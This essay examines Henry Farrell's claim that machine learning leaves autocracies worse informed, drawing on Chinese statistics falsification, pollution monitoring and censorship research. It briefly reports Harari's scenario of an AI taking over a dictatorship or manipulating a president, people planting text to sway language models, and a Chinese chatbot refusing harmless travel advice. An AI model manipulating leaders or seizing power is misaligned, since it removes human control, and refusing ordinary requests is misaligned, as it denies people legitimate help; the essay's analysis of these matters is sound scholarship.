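# Henry Farrell's argument that machine learning worsens the information problems of autocracies

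## The argument and the ideas behind it

Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues that machine learning may leave authoritarian governments worse informed. Machine learning is software that finds statistical patterns in data and uses them to classify or predict. Many commentators expect it to strengthen autocracies, since phones, cameras and payment records give a government large amounts of data about its citizens and software can now sort through it. Farrell argued the opposite in November 2019 in *Seeing Like a Finite State Machine*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber. He and two other political scientists, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, published a fuller version, *Spirals of Delusion*, in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022. China is the main example in both.

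The dispute is about whether more data about citizens gives a ruler a better understanding of them. Social scientists had reasons to doubt this long before machine learning became part of the debate.

### Why autocrats know so little

The economist Ronald Wintrobe gave the problem its usual name, the dictator's dilemma. Wintrobe (2001), in *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship*, describes it as every dictator's insecurity about how much support he really has. Frightened people avoid saying anything that might displease the ruler, so the more he represses, the less he can tell who supports him. The standard illustration is Nicolae Ceaușescu, who addressed a crowd from a balcony in Bucharest in late 1989. His own party officials had assembled the crowd, but it jeered him. Film of the event shows his shock, and he was dead within four days.

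Timur Kuran, also an economist, looked at the same silence from the citizens' side. He calls it preference falsification, which means saying in public what one does not privately think because honesty is risky. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), Kuran observed that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, so a small event that makes the opposition look stronger can bring down a government that seemed unshakeable. Two years later he applied the idea to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never*. He wrote that East Europeans, by hiding their antipathies, had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a revolt. If citizens do not know how many of their neighbours share their view, there may be no record from which a government could learn it.

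Whether ignorance makes a ruler less secure is a separate question. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, wrote the dilemma down as a game between a ruler and an opposition. Neither knows whether the ruler is popular, and both see a public signal such as a cheering crowd. A popular ruler always gets the cheers. An unpopular one gets them with probability q, which rises with repression because frightened people cheer too. If both sides begin by giving the ruler a chance p of being popular, then after the cheers that chance becomes

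p / (p + (1 − p)q).

Suppose p is 40 percent. In a mild regime where q is 10 percent, cheering raises the estimate to 87 percent. In a harsh regime where q is 90 percent, cheering raises it only to 43 percent, so it is nearly worthless as evidence. The ruler must then decide whether to send out the security forces without knowing whether there is a threat.

But in the model, repression also makes it cheaper to send out the forces, because the ruler is already paying them. The most repressive rulers therefore mobilise every time and survive, even when they are badly informed, while rulers in the middle range of repression take the gamble that Ceaușescu lost. The version published in 2025 adds that partly competitive elections can allow a ruler to repress more, because they release some discontent in a controlled way.

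### Legibility and learning from data

Wintrobe and Kuran explain why people mislead the state. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), James Scott explained how a state's own records can mislead it even when nobody lies. Scott used the term legibility for simplifying a society into categories and figures that a state can read and act on. Surveyors and census takers leave out whatever does not fit the form. High modernism was his term for the confidence that experts can then rebuild society to match the simplified plan.

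Farrell partly explains the decline of the Soviet Union this way. The bureaucracy could act only on its simplified picture of the country, its actions changed the country for the worse, and each misunderstanding led to more bad decisions. By the Brezhnev years, everyone pretended that things were normal because everyone else did.

Machine learning also sorts people and things into categories. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, call it an "engine of classification", like traditional bureaucracy, though it sorts people very differently. A model learns its categories by finding patterns in examples, called training data. Farrell, in *AI as Governance* (2025), uses the textbook case of pictures that people have labelled "cat" or "dog". The software adjusts itself until its guesses match the labels. If most of the cats in the pictures are indoors, it may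 later mistake an indoor dog for a cat, because it has learned a pattern that holds in the examples but not for animals in general.

Many commercial systems keep learning after this first stage. YouTube's software predicts which video will keep a viewer watching, and the viewer's next click shows whether the prediction was right. The software adjusts its predictions to raise its score on an objective function, a formula the programmers supply for rating outcomes. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's outputs change the data it later receives. The loop corrects errors here because viewers have no reason to fake interest in a video that bores them. A loop can also enlarge errors if the new data reflect the system's own earlier mistakes.

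### The view Farrell opposes

The best-known statement of the opposite case is the historian Yuval Noah Harari's essay in *The Atlantic*, *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), which treats democracy and dictatorship as two systems for processing data. Democracies spread information and decisions over many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate both in one place. In the twentieth century this concentration was inefficient because nobody could process so much information fast enough, which Harari counts among the reasons the Soviet economy fell so far behind the American one. He argues that AI could reverse this because machine learning works better with more data, and that the old handicap of autocracies "may become their decisive advantage". A government that ignores privacy and puts everything about a billion people into one database will get better algorithms than a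 government with partial records on a million.

Harari's example is a state that orders all its citizens to have their DNA sequenced, and the reasoning is good for DNA because nobody can falsify a genome to please an official. People can, however, lie about their opinions. Harari imagines a future North Korea that gets round this by making everyone wear a bracelet that records blood pressure and other bodily signs, so that the police can detect anger at a picture of the leader without asking anyone. But the software would need examples of people known to be angry at the leader, and such people hide their anger. Engineers could train it on anger in general, but a racing pulse in front of the leader's portrait might just as well be a sign of fear.

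Harari has since become less one-sided. In the Spotmedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says that dictatorships are far more vulnerable than democracies to takeover by an algorithm. Even an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still be opposed by Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press. His worry differs from Farrell's because it concerns a system that seizes power rather than one that learns from bad data, but both start from the concentration of power that Harari had earlier presented as a possible advantage.

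### From frightened people to growing errors

Farrell wrote the 2019 post against a similar view that he saw taking hold in Washington, that data gathering and machine learning were turning China into an all-efficient ["Technocratic Leviathan"] in which the strengths of surveillance add to those of repression. He instead described their combination as "weakness reinforcing weakness".

Even without software, autocracies get poor information, because citizens hide what they think and officials distort the figures their careers depend on. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, treats it as almost a rule that people manipulate politically important data in this way. Repression may also worsen a dictator's information by changing whom he appoints. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a University of Chicago working paper, models a dictator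 whose repression means he would face worse consequences if he lost power. It is therefore rational for him to prefer loyal subordinates to competent ones, even though he then makes worse decisions and ends up in an informational bubble.

A model that learns from such records learns the distortion too. Farrell and colleagues give the American example of Amazon, which trained a recruitment system on résumés that human recruiters had already judged. The system then discriminated against women, as the recruiters had. In an autocracy, the leader's ideology also shapes what the state uses the software for, which outcomes count as success and how officials interpret the results. In *The Skynet That Failed* (2019), a reply to Farrell's post, Adam Elkus adds that ideology has an effect even earlier, when state agencies decide what data to collect. Farrell also feared that deference to the leader's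 doctrine and deference to machine learning as a kind of magic would reinforce each other, since an official who doubts a result has to doubt both.

The government then acts on the output, and its actions change the next round of data. More police in a distrusted neighbourhood make more arrests there. When software deletes complaints about a policy, the leadership loses the warning they gave. In both cases the new records seem to confirm the old decision.

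All this can happen in a democracy too, as Farrell says, but there victims of a biased system can protest or go to court, journalists can expose it, and voters can remove the people who bought it. Farrell concedes that people find it harder to mobilise against an algorithm than against open discrimination. In an autocracy, people who notice an error have good reason to keep quiet, and those at the top may not know that anything needs correcting.

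The comparison between regimes depends on this difference in correction, which is the easiest part of the argument to overstate. Autocracies do seek honest information, by setting up petition systems and running opinion polls that only officials may read. After years of presenting his antipoverty campaign as a triumph of big data and AI, Xi Jinping acknowledged that some officials had gamed the poverty figures. So correction does exist in China, though it is weak and late. Farrell allowed for this in 2019, when he wrote that correction would be "weaker" under authoritarian rule and might "barely even exist" only in its extreme forms.

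Where correction fails, errors grow without anyone in charge seeing them. Farrell expected this to worsen discrimination against out-groups, such as the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China who were already suffering it. He also expected planning disasters that would be harder to spot than the ones Scott described, and therefore more damaging. The 2022 essay added a danger to other countries, since software that amplifies nationalist bias could strengthen factions that want to take territory. Elkus had already raised a version of this in 2019. He worried less that China would perfect authoritarian rule than that its machinery would make a military crisis with the West harder to manage.

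The essay also predicts resentment and eventually unrest, but its reasoning here is weaker. In the model that Gehlbach and colleagues built, a sufficiently repressive ruler stays in power without knowing what people think. A reader who commented under Farrell's 2023 post made a similar argument from history. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949, through the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution, and the reader credited its survival to a cohesive elite and a close bond between party and army rather than to good data about public opinion. A regime can survive errors that ruin its subjects' lives, so the claim that machine learning will lead autocrats into bad decisions is better supported than the claim that it will bring them down.

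### What democracies should do about it

Farrell and colleagues advise rival governments neither to sit back while machine learning worsens an autocracy's information problems nor to help the process along. The United States could, for instance, corrupt Chinese administrative data or seed Chinese social media with falsehoods, but false beliefs would spread back to democracies, and a nuclear-armed state that misreads the world is a danger to everyone. They would prefer governments to agree on shared rules for AI. They see an opening in disagreements among Chinese agencies about how to regulate the technology, because some agencies recognise, at least implicitly, that it carries dangers for the government too. Work on common principles could spread that knowledge.

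If bad news rarely reaches the top of an autocracy, as the diagnosis holds, the advice may not get there either, because a warning about AI is also bad news. The warning may have a better chance than most bad news, because it concerns the ruler's own survival and blames nobody in particular.

### From conjecture to open question

Farrell has never presented the argument as an established finding, but he has stated it with varying confidence. In 2019 he called it "no more than a plausible conjecture". The 2022 essay was much more confident and said that autocracies would propel themselves into "an imaginary world" the more they relied on machine learning. A year later Farrell wrote that the essay's bold statements were "better described as plausibility claims" and that nobody should have staked their life on them. He was welcoming a statistical test of a closely similar argument, which Eddie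 Yang, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, had thought of independently.

By 2025, Farrell was arguing that AI may help authoritarians sift vast quantities of data, but may also harden their political biases and make them less able to see what their survival depends on. He added that the subject had received far less research than it deserved.

Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, are more agnostic in *AI as Social Technology* (2026). The paper is mostly about large language models, which are machine-learning models trained on vast amounts of text that can answer questions and write. They say no one really knows whether powerful AI will make societies much more vulnerable to authoritarian rule. They grant that it "certainly increases" a regime's power to monitor citizens at scale, but they doubt its power to predict unrest,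 because a state that represses open dissent also represses the behaviour from which a model could learn. Anastasopoulos and Lian make nearly the same distinction in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026). They argue that AI can make repression cheaper and more precise in the short run, but that a binding constraint limits its use in predicting and pre-empting opposition on a large scale.

Farrell and Shalizi also consider how language models might affect a bureaucracy such as China's. Senior officials could have a model assess their juniors, which might well strengthen the centre. But the juniors write or commission many of the documents the model would draw on, so the existing contest between senior and junior officials would continue through the model. A language model could also improve coordination by explaining in detail how a party strategy applies to making ball bearings, even if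 no senior official had ever written about the subject. But Chinese developers train their models to avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and officials who came to rely on models with such gaps might find it harder to notice problems that the doctrine leaves out. Their "hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies with language models will be less controllable than either critics or enthusiasts expect.

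This is a considerable retreat from the 2022 argument, in which the direction of the effect seemed settled. In the later work, the outcome depends on who controls the model's inputs and who can question its outputs.

### Two premises that have aged differently

One reason for the retreat is that the original argument did not separate its premise about technology from its premise about data. On technology, the 2019 post argued that machine learning was much less universally effective than its reputation suggested, and the 2022 essay described it as narrow. Netflix's model of its viewers would almost certainly differ from Amazon's model of the same people. Skill at serving short videos would not carry over to weapons, and human engineers had to transfer any lesson from one field to another.

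Large language models have made that claim out of date. Farrell and Shalizi themselves describe the same kind of model writing computer code, translating between the jargons of different armed services and piecing together information from files scattered across an organisation. A senior Pentagon official wants employees to use AI agents to check proposed actions against the national defence strategy. Nobody had to build a separate learning system for each of these jobs. An argument against Harari that relied on machine learning being weak would now be hard to defend.

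The argument assumes that people who fear the state, or whose careers depend on it, falsify the data it records. More capable software does not change this. If villagers praise a policy they hate, a better model will predict their praise more accurately. Greater capability helps only when the state also has some records that fear has not distorted, against which the software can check the rest. Yang's experiment is consistent with this, since uncensored posts from abroad improved a censorship model far more than extra domestic posts did. How much machine learning worsens an autocracy's information problems should therefore vary from one use to another, depending on how many honest sources the government still has.

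## Officials who falsify the figures they are judged by

Chinese officials have long supplied the figures by which their superiors judge them. The practice did most harm during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign for rapid growth in farming and industry. Local officials exaggerated their harvests to win praise, and the central government, believing them, took its usual percentage of the reported grain to feed the cities. Suppose a county harvests 100 tonnes, reports 200 and owes 30 percent. It hands over 60 tonnes and keeps 40, when an honest report would have left it with 70. Along with Mao's other policies, this caused the famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed approximately thirty million people, as Wallace (2014) recounts in *Juking the Stats?*

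Wallace thinks later leaders learned from the famine that falsification had to stay within bounds. In The China Project's interview *How the Chinese Communist Party controls data*, he says that nobody reports 300 percent growth, because everyone would recognise the lie. Instead, an ambitious official tries to report slightly more than his rivals.

### Promotion by GDP

Party documents list economic growth among the grounds for promotion, although connections and tax collection may count for more at the highest levels. The officials competing for promotion have some control over the statisticians who calculate local GDP. Their superiors know this. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2007, Li Keqiang, who later became premier, called GDP figures "man-made" and said he preferred data on electricity consumption, rail cargo and bank loans.

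Wallace turned Li's remark into a test. Electricity use normally rises and falls with GDP, but it makes few headlines, so officials have less reason to alter it. For each province and year he calculated

gap = reported GDP growth − growth in electricity consumption.

A wide gap between GDP growth and electricity growth is weak evidence by itself, because a province can grow through services that use little power. But if officials inflate GDP to help their careers, the gap should widen in years when a province changes its party secretary or governor. In data on thirty provinces from 2000 to 2009, it was about one percentage point wider in those years. In quarterly data for 2001 to 2008, based on electricity production, the increase was between 1.2 and 1.6 points, which is enough to move a province from a middling growth rate of 10 percent to near the top of the provincial rankings.

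The annual result is only suggestive. Wallace's basic estimate is 1.02 points with a standard error of 0.52, so the true effect could be close to zero or close to two points. Three of his four annual estimates are statistically significant only at the lenient 10 percent level. Departing leaders might also have caused a real boom by spending on services or construction, though the effect remained when he allowed for both. Electricity is also an imperfect yardstick. Around the turn of the century, Beijing was closing small coal mines on safety grounds, which gave people a reason to hide coal use. Coal use was under-reported, and a later correction made the electricity series jump in 2002.

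In his 2022 book, *Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts*, Wallace asks why Beijing relied on so few numbers. After Mao's death the party justified its rule by economic growth rather than revolution, and it judged local governments through what Wallace calls a "limited, quantified vision". Officials received annual scores, typically out of 100, in which economic development might be worth 15 points, tax revenue 10 and environmental protection 3. A few targets carried a veto, so serious unrest could block a promotion however well the official had done otherwise. The system delivered growth, but pollution, debt and corruption also built up, and the scores gave officials little reason to look for them. When growth slowed as well, Xi Jinping responded by campaigning against corruption and concentrating power in the central government and in himself.

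According to Patricia Thornton's review, the most disputed claim in Wallace's *Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts* is that Beijing chose to monitor local officials so little. Wallace argues that the centre could look more closely when it wanted to, and that not doing so gave local officials room to try capitalist methods without provoking the party's old guard. Other scholars describe a leadership that monitored local experiments closely and learned from them. If Wallace is right, some of an autocracy's ignorance is deliberate, and better software will not remove it.

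Beijing gave provincial leaders a ceiling for industrial accidents. Wallace found that many provinces reported totals just below it and almost none reported totals just above it, which is hard to explain without falsification. But accidents did fall. An official under pressure to meet a target may improve conditions and then lie about the remaining gap, so a falsified figure can still reflect a good deal of what happened.

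### Wuhan and the poverty campaign

China had tried to fix this problem for infectious diseases. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the government expanded its disease-reporting system and added automated alerts, as the China scholar Dali Yang (2026) describes. Lv, Luo and Duckett explain in *Centralization vs. Decentralization in COVID-19 Responses* that the government wanted to centralise early reporting because SARS had shown that the old arrangements were weak.

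The new system could send an automated alert only after someone entered a case, and in December 2019 that first step failed. A deputy head of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention later conceded that Wuhan's health commission had not activated direct reporting "that expeditiously". The centre's director, Gao Fu, learned of the outbreak on the evening of 30 December, when he scanned group chats and noticed that the commission had issued two internal notices about unusual pneumonia cases. Dali Yang's account of this appears in The China Project's *Cover-ups and mess-ups in Wuhan* (2020). Farrell, Newman and Wallace add that the city kept reporting no new cases until important local political meetings were over, and that the authorities punished Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned of a SARS-like illness.

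The antipoverty campaign went wrong differently. Farrell and colleagues describe officials who pushed people out of their rural homes and into urban apartments to improve the poverty statistics. Some of these people later fell back into poverty, and Xi wondered whether "uniform quantitative targets" were the right approach. The figures may have been accurate when officials recorded them, in which case an auditor looking for false entries would have found none.

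These cases are good evidence for the first half of Farrell's argument, that the data reaching an autocrat are distorted, but none shows that software trained on such data enlarges the distortion, which is the second half. The harvest reports and Wallace's GDP data predate the wide use of machine learning in government. In the two later cases officials did the damage themselves, even though Xi credited AI with helping the poverty campaign. Rivalry between officials was enough to make the false harvest figures grow.

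### Language models in the hierarchy

Farrell and Shalizi imagine senior officials using a language model to assess their juniors. A junior official could then tell his staff to fill the internal files with favourable documents. People outside government already try to plant text to sway such models.

Such an assessment could be harder to discount than a GDP figure. Li Keqiang knew which number was inflated and which others to check it against. A language model condenses many documents into fluent prose. Farrell and Shalizi point out that users cannot in practice know what it has filtered out, so they cannot easily compensate for it. Models that perform well on average also tend to do worse on rare or new events. Such a summary might miss a few cases of an unfamiliar pneumonia scattered through a city's routine paperwork.

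A model that officials used to interpret party doctrine might hide problems the doctrine leaves out, and Farrell and Shalizi mention the Maoist harvest figures as a precedent. The model might also be inconsistent. Its answer can depend on how somebody words the question, so an official with his own agenda could rephrase it until he got an answer that permitted what he already wanted to do. If the party trained the model to give everyone the same answer, it would lose some of the leeway that lets local officials adapt a policy to circumstances Beijing doesn't know about.

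All this is conjecture, and Farrell and Shalizi give no example of a Chinese ministry that has judged its staff this way. A model might also help the central government by comparing files from many offices and flagging a county whose glowing report does not fit its tax receipts.

### Readings that bypass officials

The best evidence against Farrell's pessimism comes from air pollution. Local environmental bureaus used to collect their own readings and send them to the central authority, which did not validate them. The bureaus could leave out the worst hours or write down a lower number. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, found that between 2001 and 2010 about half of the cities they studied reported suspicious figures around the government's cut-off for a "blue-sky day".

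The government then connected the monitors to a network that sends readings to Beijing in real time and raises an alert when nearby stations disagree. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared readings of PM10, airborne particles no more than ten micrometres across, just before and after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 percent of the average reading after automation, and stayed higher. Their city-by-city estimates of the jump averaged roughly 30 percent, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022).

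Greenstone and colleagues found no jump in satellite measurements of haze, so the air itself had not become dirtier. The instruments that measured PM10 were also the same as before. Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide mattered much less to an official's score, and their reported levels barely changed. The increase in reported PM10 was statistically significant in 33 of the 74 cities they could examine individually. Under-reporting was more common in poorer cities and cities with dirtier air.

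They also trained a neural network on the readings taken after automation, together with satellite and weather data, to estimate what the earlier readings should have been. Its estimates averaged 29 percent above the figures officials had reported. Here a model trained on accurate data corrected falsified data, which is the reverse of what Farrell feared. Jiang and Wallace (2017), in *Informal Institutions and Authoritarian Information Systems*, applied a similar idea to GDP. They used a machine-learning method called a random forest to estimate a plausible growth rate, and treated the excess in the reported rate as a measure of falsification. Leaders with informal ties to their superiors falsified less, perhaps because they already expected promotion.

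Officials can still interfere with a sensor. When a monitoring station in Xi'an moved to a new roof in 2016, one official got hold of its key and memorised the password. He and a colleague repeatedly went in and stuffed the samplers with cotton yarn, according to a court summary published by InforMEA, an environmental-law database. Seven people received sentences of 15 to 22 months, according to Caixin Global's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi'an Air Pollution Readings* (2018). *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data* (Li Rongde, 2018) reports that after an incident with a water truck, the environment ministry, which ran more than 1,300 stations, admitted that punishments for such interference were too weak. But breaking into a station is riskier and takes more work than writing down a false number, and the rise in reported pollution lasted despite the interference.

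Satellites provide a similar check on GDP, because places become brighter at night as their economies grow and a finance ministry cannot easily fake the light. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared reported GDP with night-time light in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. The same percentage increase in light came with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies, even after he allowed for many other differences between countries. He concluded that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent, so a true rate of 2 percent would be reported as 2.7 percent.

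This is an average, and it assumes that light and real growth have the same relationship under both kinds of government after accounting for other differences. Another finding makes it more likely that the exaggeration is deliberate. Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy in a *Q&A* (2022) that autocracies do not inflate their trade figures, which other countries can check against their own. The exaggeration is concentrated in public investment and government consumption, for which outsiders have no matching records.

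### Why loyalty is harder to measure

An automatic monitor works because it sends air quality readings to the ministry without going through an official. The amount of dust does not depend on who measures it, and satellite data can be used to check the readings. But a government can learn whether people are loyal only from the people themselves. Fear gives them a reason to lie, and the government has no independent measure of private opinion to check their answers against.

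Much of what governments want to know is harder to measure than dust but easier to measure than loyalty. An infection is physical, but it enters the statistics only if a patient takes a test and a doctor reports it. When China dropped its zero-COVID policy in 2022, the official count fell partly because testing did. Even when a sensor is good, somebody has to decide where to put it. Wallace notes that Beijing once moved monitoring sites to suburbs with cleaner air, where even accurate readings would have given a misleading picture of the city.

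Farrell's argument needs a narrower scope than "the information problems of autocracies". Unlike Mao, a ruler today could check a harvest report against satellite images, using software trained to recognise healthy crops. Technology can leave an autocrat better informed about crops, smoke and perhaps much of GDP, if he wants to know. The argument is more persuasive about whether resettled villagers resent their new apartments or whether officials believe in the policy they carry out.

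## Censorship software trained on censored speech

### What complaints are worth to a ruler

Social media gives a government a record of what people resent, and the record does not have to pass through local officials. That matters in China because, as Farrell and Shalizi note, lower-level officials have forcibly discouraged people from complaining to the central authorities. A post about a corrupt mayor may reach Beijing when a petition cannot. But the mayor's other victims can also read it, and they may learn that they are not alone. Deleting such posts lowers the risk of protest, but it also deprives the government of the information in them.

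The 2022 essay draws on research suggesting that Chinese censors handled this trade-off by being selective. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts summarized their finding in the title of a 2013 article, *How censorship in China allows government criticism but silences collective expression*. A ruler who censors this way can read about a corrupt mayor and still prevent a demonstration outside the mayor's office. But according to Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, the government completely suppresses information about dissidents. On subjects such as Taiwan and ethnic minorities, it allows discussion but removes views that depart from the official line.

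China had 1.05 billion internet users by 2023, and censors have to tell their complaints from their calls to action. Nathan Law (2026), a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, describes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* how WeChat, Weibo and Douyin turned to software that scans text, photos and video and can block a message before it arrives. He gives an example from September 2025, when microphones at a military parade picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. A WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality. The message showed on the user's computer but disappeared from his phone, and the colleague never received it.

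### How repression spoils the training data

Censorship software typically learns from posts that someone has already marked as acceptable or sensitive. It scores each new post, and the platform blocks those that score above a threshold. Blocking a harmless post is a false positive, and letting a sensitive one through is a false negative. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, which *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* treats as an unavoidable dilemma for rulers.

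A platform can keep copies of the posts it deletes and use them to train the software, so self-censorship is a bigger problem than deletion. People who expect punishment keep quiet, praise policies they dislike (Kuran's preference falsification) or switch to puns and code words. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) takes its name from the way such repression, together with propaganda, distorts the data from which AI learns. Eddie Yang had earlier called the censor's version of the problem a "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", in an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

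In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* (2026), Yang, who is now at Purdue University, tested how much the problem harms a censor. He scored the political sensitivity of about 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, using a model that a Chinese social media company had built. This let him approximate the methods of working censors. Farrell does not know how Yang obtained the model. Because the scores come from software, they may share some of the blind spots that Yang was studying. If so, he may have underestimated the problem.

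He found that AI became less accurate at censorship as prior censorship and repression increased. For example, if people in a lightly censored city write openly, and in many different wordings, that the mayor stole the relief money, a model trained on their posts can learn to recognize accusations of theft. In a heavily censored city, the only surviving complaint might be that the mayor has grown fat this winter. A model trained there may learn to block remarks about weight but miss an open accusation of theft.

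The loss of accuracy was larger in political crises, when people begin to write what they had kept to themselves. In an interview with the political scientist Rory Truex, *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Roberts explains that the model has had no examples of such posts to learn from, and that they all arrive at once. China's 2022 protests against COVID lockdowns fit this pattern, but they are weak evidence about software in particular. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* reports that the protests grew over months despite extensive online censorship. Some protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which contain no words for a text model to detect, but human censors might have struggled with them too.

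One reader of Farrell's 2023 post doubted that people reveal their true preferences in a crisis. The reader may well be right, since an angry crowd can also frighten people into saying things they do not believe. This hardly matters to a censor, because an insincere call to protest is as dangerous as a sincere one, but it matters much more to a ruler who wants to know what people think.

Yang also tried the usual remedy of adding more data, but extra posts from inside China brought only negligible improvement. More data reduces chance errors but not a bias that all the data share. Suppose 30 percent of people oppose a policy, but two thirds of them post praise for it. If everyone posts once, only 10 percent of posts express opposition. A random sample of 1,000 posts would put opposition at 10 percent, give or take about two points. A sample of a million would shrink the margin of error to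 less than a tenth of a point, but the estimate would still be about 20 points too low. Similarly, a censorship model will learn little from another million cautious posts about what people write when they stop being cautious.

### Foreign posts as a correction

Accuracy improved significantly when Yang added Chinese-language posts from Twitter. Twitter users discussed similar subjects without Chinese censorship, so their posts contained the blunt criticism that Weibo lacked. In Yang's words, "the existence of the free world can help boost AI's ability to censor". A reader of Farrell's post compared this to an old joke in which communism conquers the world but the Soviets keep Finland capitalist so they know what goods should cost.

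Farrell, Newman and Wallace did not consider in 2022 that foreign posts can correct a model without anyone inside the country having to speak up. The government can also keep its citizens off a foreign platform while its engineers collect data there.

Law thinks the correction is only partial. People on Weibo and WeChat use homophones, euphemisms and cultural references that seldom appear on Western platforms, and foreign workers hired to label or write sensitive posts would often miss them. He adds that in academic simulations, imported data did not make up for the bias in domestic data. This is compatible with Yang's result, since a model can improve a lot and still perform worse than one trained on what Chinese citizens would freely say.

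Law advises Chinese users of Western platforms to write plainly, so that censors cannot collect examples of coded speech from their posts. But Yang's experiment suggests that censors can also use plain criticism from these platforms, since it is scarce on Weibo.

Human reviewers provide another correction. Law says software makes the first pass and people decide the ambiguous cases. Leaked documents analysed by InterSecLab show a similar division of labour in the censorship technology that China exports, where analysts also adjust the system's sensitivity. A new phrase may get through at first but not last long, as when posts about living to 150 spiked on Chinese platforms before censors suppressed them. The accuracy of a model working alone therefore understates what software and reviewers can do together. Law hopes that a slowing economy will make reviewers harder to afford, but he acknowledges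 that nobody knows whether AI has significantly reduced the overall cost of public security.

### A poor censor and a blind ruler

Yang's study provides some of the evidence missing from the cases of falsified statistics, because it shows software performing worse when repression has shaped its data. But it measures how accurately the software censors, while Farrell's argument is about what rulers know. When the software misses an angry post, the post stays online, which makes it harder to keep order but lets officials read it. A ruler whose software censors poorly could therefore be better informed than one whose software catches everything.

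The problem is worse for the ruler if he uses a similar model to gauge public opinion, for example by counting hostile posts. Every hostile post the model misses then makes him look more popular than he is, and he has no easy way to discover the error. Yang's experiment didn't test for this danger, but it makes it more plausible.

Farrell's spiral also requires errors to grow over repeated rounds, as people change how they write and each new model learns from the changed posts. Yang's comparison of more and less repression suggests how errors might arise in one round, but it does not examine later rounds. Roberts and Pan, in the interview with Truex, describe censorship as a game of cat and mouse in which each side adapts to the other. Accuracy might then fall after each new code word and recover once the censors learned it. To distinguish this pattern from Farrell's spiral, a researcher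 would have to follow a model through several rounds of deletion, adaptation and retraining.

Software can also be useful to the state even if it doesn't judge individual posts well. In *AI-tocracy*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) studied an automated censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company sells. They compared its decisions with those of human censors and examined how it responded to disguised keywords, collective action and other political threats. They found that its decisions differed notably from the human ones, and concluded that its main strength is profiling users on a large scale and sorting information into categories.

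A profile can draw on everything a person has written, so the software has many chances to notice something. If it detects 60 percent of sensitive posts and its misses are independent of one another, the chance that it detects at least one of a user's five sensitive posts is

1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99 percent.

The software's misses will often be correlated. Someone who keeps using a code word that the software does not recognize could write five posts, or fifty, without detection. More posts also mean more chances of a false positive, so a loyal user who posts often is more likely to come under suspicion than one who posts rarely.

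### Language models as censors

Large language models weaken Yang's result, at least for censorship. Developers routinely train them on text from many countries, so they start with much of the foreign material that Yang had to add. A platform can also give such a model a written instruction, such as flagging posts that mock the leader, without first collecting thousands of examples from Weibo. A language model can often work out an unfamiliar joke from its parts, contrary to Law's claim that AI "cannot censor ideas it has never read".

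Direct evidence on this point is thin. *A Classification System Approach in Predicting Chinese Censorship* (2025) compared ways of predicting which Weibo posts censors would remove. BERT, an early language model that Google had trained on general text, outperformed four simpler models that relied on word frequencies. The comparison does not show how much of the advantage came from foreign text and how much from BERT being a better model.

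Pan and Xu's study of chatbots bears on the question indirectly. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models from 2023 and 2025, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. The questions concerned events censored on social media, subjects in Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time.

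These refusals could have come from gaps in censored training data or from deliberate restrictions, so Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English. If gaps in Chinese-language text were the main cause, the Chinese models should have refused far less often in English. All the models refused more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused much less often on 30 less sensitive topics.

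Deliberate restriction fits this pattern better, and Chinese rules require it. Since August 2023, developers have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent prohibited content. Most must also pass a security assessment before releasing a model to the public. The version of ChatGLM that refused least often predates those rules, although its academic origins may also explain its lower refusal rate. Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

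A system must recognize a question about a banned protest in order to refuse it, and a censor needs the same ability. Chinese developers have evidently built systems that can do this in both Chinese and English. But Pan and Xu mostly used subjects that the government had already censored, so their results do not show how well the models would handle a new slogan. The models can also refuse harmless questions. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao.

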